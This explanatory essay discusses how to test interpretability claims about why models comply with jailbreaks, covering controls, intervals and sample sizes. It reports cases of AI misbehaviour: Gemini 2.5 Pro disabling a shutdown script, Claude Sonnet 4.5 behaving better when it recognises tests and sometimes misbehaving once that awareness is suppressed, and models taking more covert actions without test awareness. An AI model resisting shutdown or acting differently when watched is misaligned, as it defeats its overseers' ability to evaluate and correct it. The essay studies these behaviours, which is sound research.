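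Answered and refused requests can differ even when they use the same wrapper. The refused ones may contain more alarming words, which could attract attention whether or not attention affects the outcome. Researchers should therefore balance the two groups by topic and wording, and choose the heads, positions and averaging rule before seeing which requests the model answered.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gives an example of how to hold back data for testing predictions. It divides the test questions into one set for developing the methods, one for fixing the remaining choices and one for the final test, and analyses the final set only once. A study of jailbreaks would have to hold back whole types of wrapper as well as requests. It would also have to base its labels on the model's answers, because a score that recognises harmful requests may rank successful jailbreaks in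 the wrong order.

Eftekharizadeh's experiment also shows how much a result can depend on the control. Models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had picked a wrong option. In three models, this hint raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet the models rarely mentioned the hint when explaining their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the hint still influenced the explanations internally.

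In one model, editing the direction that encoded the hint changed the start of the explanation more than editing a random direction did. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the whole procedure with scrambled hint labels, and the resulting direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on what the hint said. A study of attention heads could use a similar control by shuffling the labels "complied" and "refused", repeating the search for important heads, and intervening on the heads it picks.

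The control should also change the model about as much as the intervention does. The random heads in Chen and colleagues' test of guard models may not have done so. When an intervention does no better than its control, Eftekharizadeh calls the claim "not established" instead of false, because the model may use a route that the experiment didn't test. Self-repair is one reason for this caution, and researchers can check for it by holding the other heads fixed.

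Testing a repair on new prompts matters because a change to a model can be narrower than expected. Joshi and colleagues point to earlier work in which edits to a model's knowledge stopped working when someone paraphrased the question.

### Twelve flips against ten

In an invented experiment, a researcher takes 30 harmful requests that a model refuses and removes the suspected heads. The model now answers 12 of them. On its own, a change in 40% of the answers looks like a large effect. But when the researcher removes the same number of random heads and tries another 30 requests, 10 answers flip. The difference is 7 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval is

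0.067 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 30 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 30)

or about −18 to +31 points. The suspected heads may matter a great deal more than random ones, or somewhat less. The experiment has shown nothing about them in particular, and it hasn't shown that they are unimportant either.

This formula assumes that the estimated difference follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) criticises that assumption for small tests of language models and recommends better-suited methods. One of these, Newcombe's interval, gives about −17 to +29 points, so the conclusion is the same here.

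With the same percentages, the usual confidence interval would exclude zero only if each group had at least about 400 requests. The researcher would need about 800 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

Testing both removals on the same requests can require far fewer requests. Suppose that among 300 requests, 100 flip under both removals, 20 flip only when the suspected heads are removed, and none flips only when the random heads are removed. The difference is still 7 points, but the interval is now about 4 to 9, compared with −1 to +14 for two separate groups of 300. The researcher should also try several random groups of heads, since Kwon's random directions had such varied effects.

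An experiment needs even fewer requests if the control flips no answers. If removing random heads had flipped none of the original 30 answers, Newcombe's interval for the difference would have been about 21 to 58 percentage points, and the small experiment would have been enough to show an effect.

### When usefulness may be enough

Some researchers think a method's usefulness matters more than a full account of the mechanism behind it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the company's interpretability team turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. One reason the team gives is that self-repair makes causal interventions hard to interpret. The team now chooses a task in today's models that stands in for a future safety problem, tries the simplest methods first, and judges them by whether they solve the task.

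The team used this approach when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a series of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. The researchers tested this diagnosis without looking inside the model, by stating in the prompt that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied.

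In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda, gives a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the leading example of useful work with partial understanding. The model had behaved so well in safety tests that its developer, Anthropic, suspected it might be recognising them as tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 artificial scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

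Anthropic then weakened directions in the model's internal values that seemed connected with tests or fiction, one at a time. Some of these directions were the difference between the model's vectors for two short prompts, such as one describing an AI undergoing testing and one describing an AI having a conversation. Every change made the model mention tests less often. Some also led it to misbehave, in at most 8 to 9% of the scenarios, whereas weakening ten random features never led to misbehavior.

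This diagnosis has the kind of evidence that attention-based diagnoses often lack, though it explains good behaviour rather than a failure and doesn't involve attention weights. The random features produced no misbehaviour in roughly 1,000 runs, so chance is a poor explanation for the 8 to 9%. The control has a gap, though, because the random features had the same strength as the other features, but Anthropic didn't equalise the strength of the directions made from pairs of prompts, one of which Google DeepMind credits with the best result. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some directions mixed awareness of tests with ethical behaviour.

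The effect also varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to a few percent, and in scenarios about financial crimes it stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. Even after the most effective change, the model behaved well in more than 90% of the scenarios, and better than the older Claude Sonnet 4 had without any change. Google DeepMind therefore overstates the finding when it writes that the tests "were measuring evaluation awareness" instead of alignment. The finding may also not carry over to later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions significantly more often than its predecessors that it is being tested, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

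Joshi and colleagues object that success on a stand-in task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. Google DeepMind accepts this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly write about lying. So they disagree mostly about how much understanding is worth the effort. A developer who wants a filter against jailbreaks can test it without explaining how it works, but saying that the model complied *because* it attended too little to the request is a claim about mechanism.

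### Matching the evidence to the decision

A single heatmap can justify running an experiment, since a wrong guess does little harm. A developer who plans to change attention heads in a released model needs evidence that the heads cause the failure and that changing them won't damage ordinary answers, because a mistake would affect every user. Similarly, Joshi and colleagues accept that results without guarantees may be enough for exploration, but think that safety-critical use requires knowing why a method works and when it will stop working.

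Higher stakes also require more tests. If a repaired model refuses all 100 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 3,000 refusals without a failure. These estimates apply only to requests like those in the test. Attackers look for different ones, so a developer who wants to rely on a repair should also test it against people who know how it works and are trying to defeat it.

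AI agents could take over some of this work, though they seem to be worse at testing hypotheses than at forming them. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had four language models explain the parts of 84 small networks whose workings were known. The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations. More of the failures came later, from incomplete test plans, code that didn't run, or hypotheses left unresolved. Newer models may do better, but if their ability to generate hypotheses improves faster than their ability to test them reliably, unsupported diagnoses could become more common.

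### What outsiders can check

Outsiders usually can't see the attention patterns of a commercial model, but they can test what a diagnosis predicts about its behaviour. If a developer says that a long role-play scene works only by diluting attention to the request, outsiders can replace the scene with neutral text of the same length. If the model then refuses, length alone didn't cause the original failure. Such tests can count against a diagnosis but rarely confirm one, because changing the text changes much more than attention.

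Outsiders who can edit a model's written reasoning can also test whether that reasoning affects its behaviour. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) describes an experiment on whether models take fewer covert actions when they recognise a test. Removing signs of this awareness from the reasoning raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment didn't require changes to the model's internals, but many companies hide their models' full reasoning, and the method can't detect awareness that a model never writes down.

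Without such an intervention, the cause often remains uncertain. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rate was partly due to its awareness of being tested. Anthropic could investigate further because it could change the model's internal activations.

A developer can let others check a diagnosis without releasing the model's weights. It can publish the prompts, the exact intervention and the result for each request, including the controls, so that others can recalculate the intervals and read the replies counted as compliance. Outsiders can also write new requests and wrappers, and have the developer run the intervention and its control on them with all settings fixed. They would still have to trust the developer to run the experiment as described. Repeating it on an open model avoids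 that problem, but the result may not apply to the developer's model, since Kwon's results differed even between two sizes of the same model.
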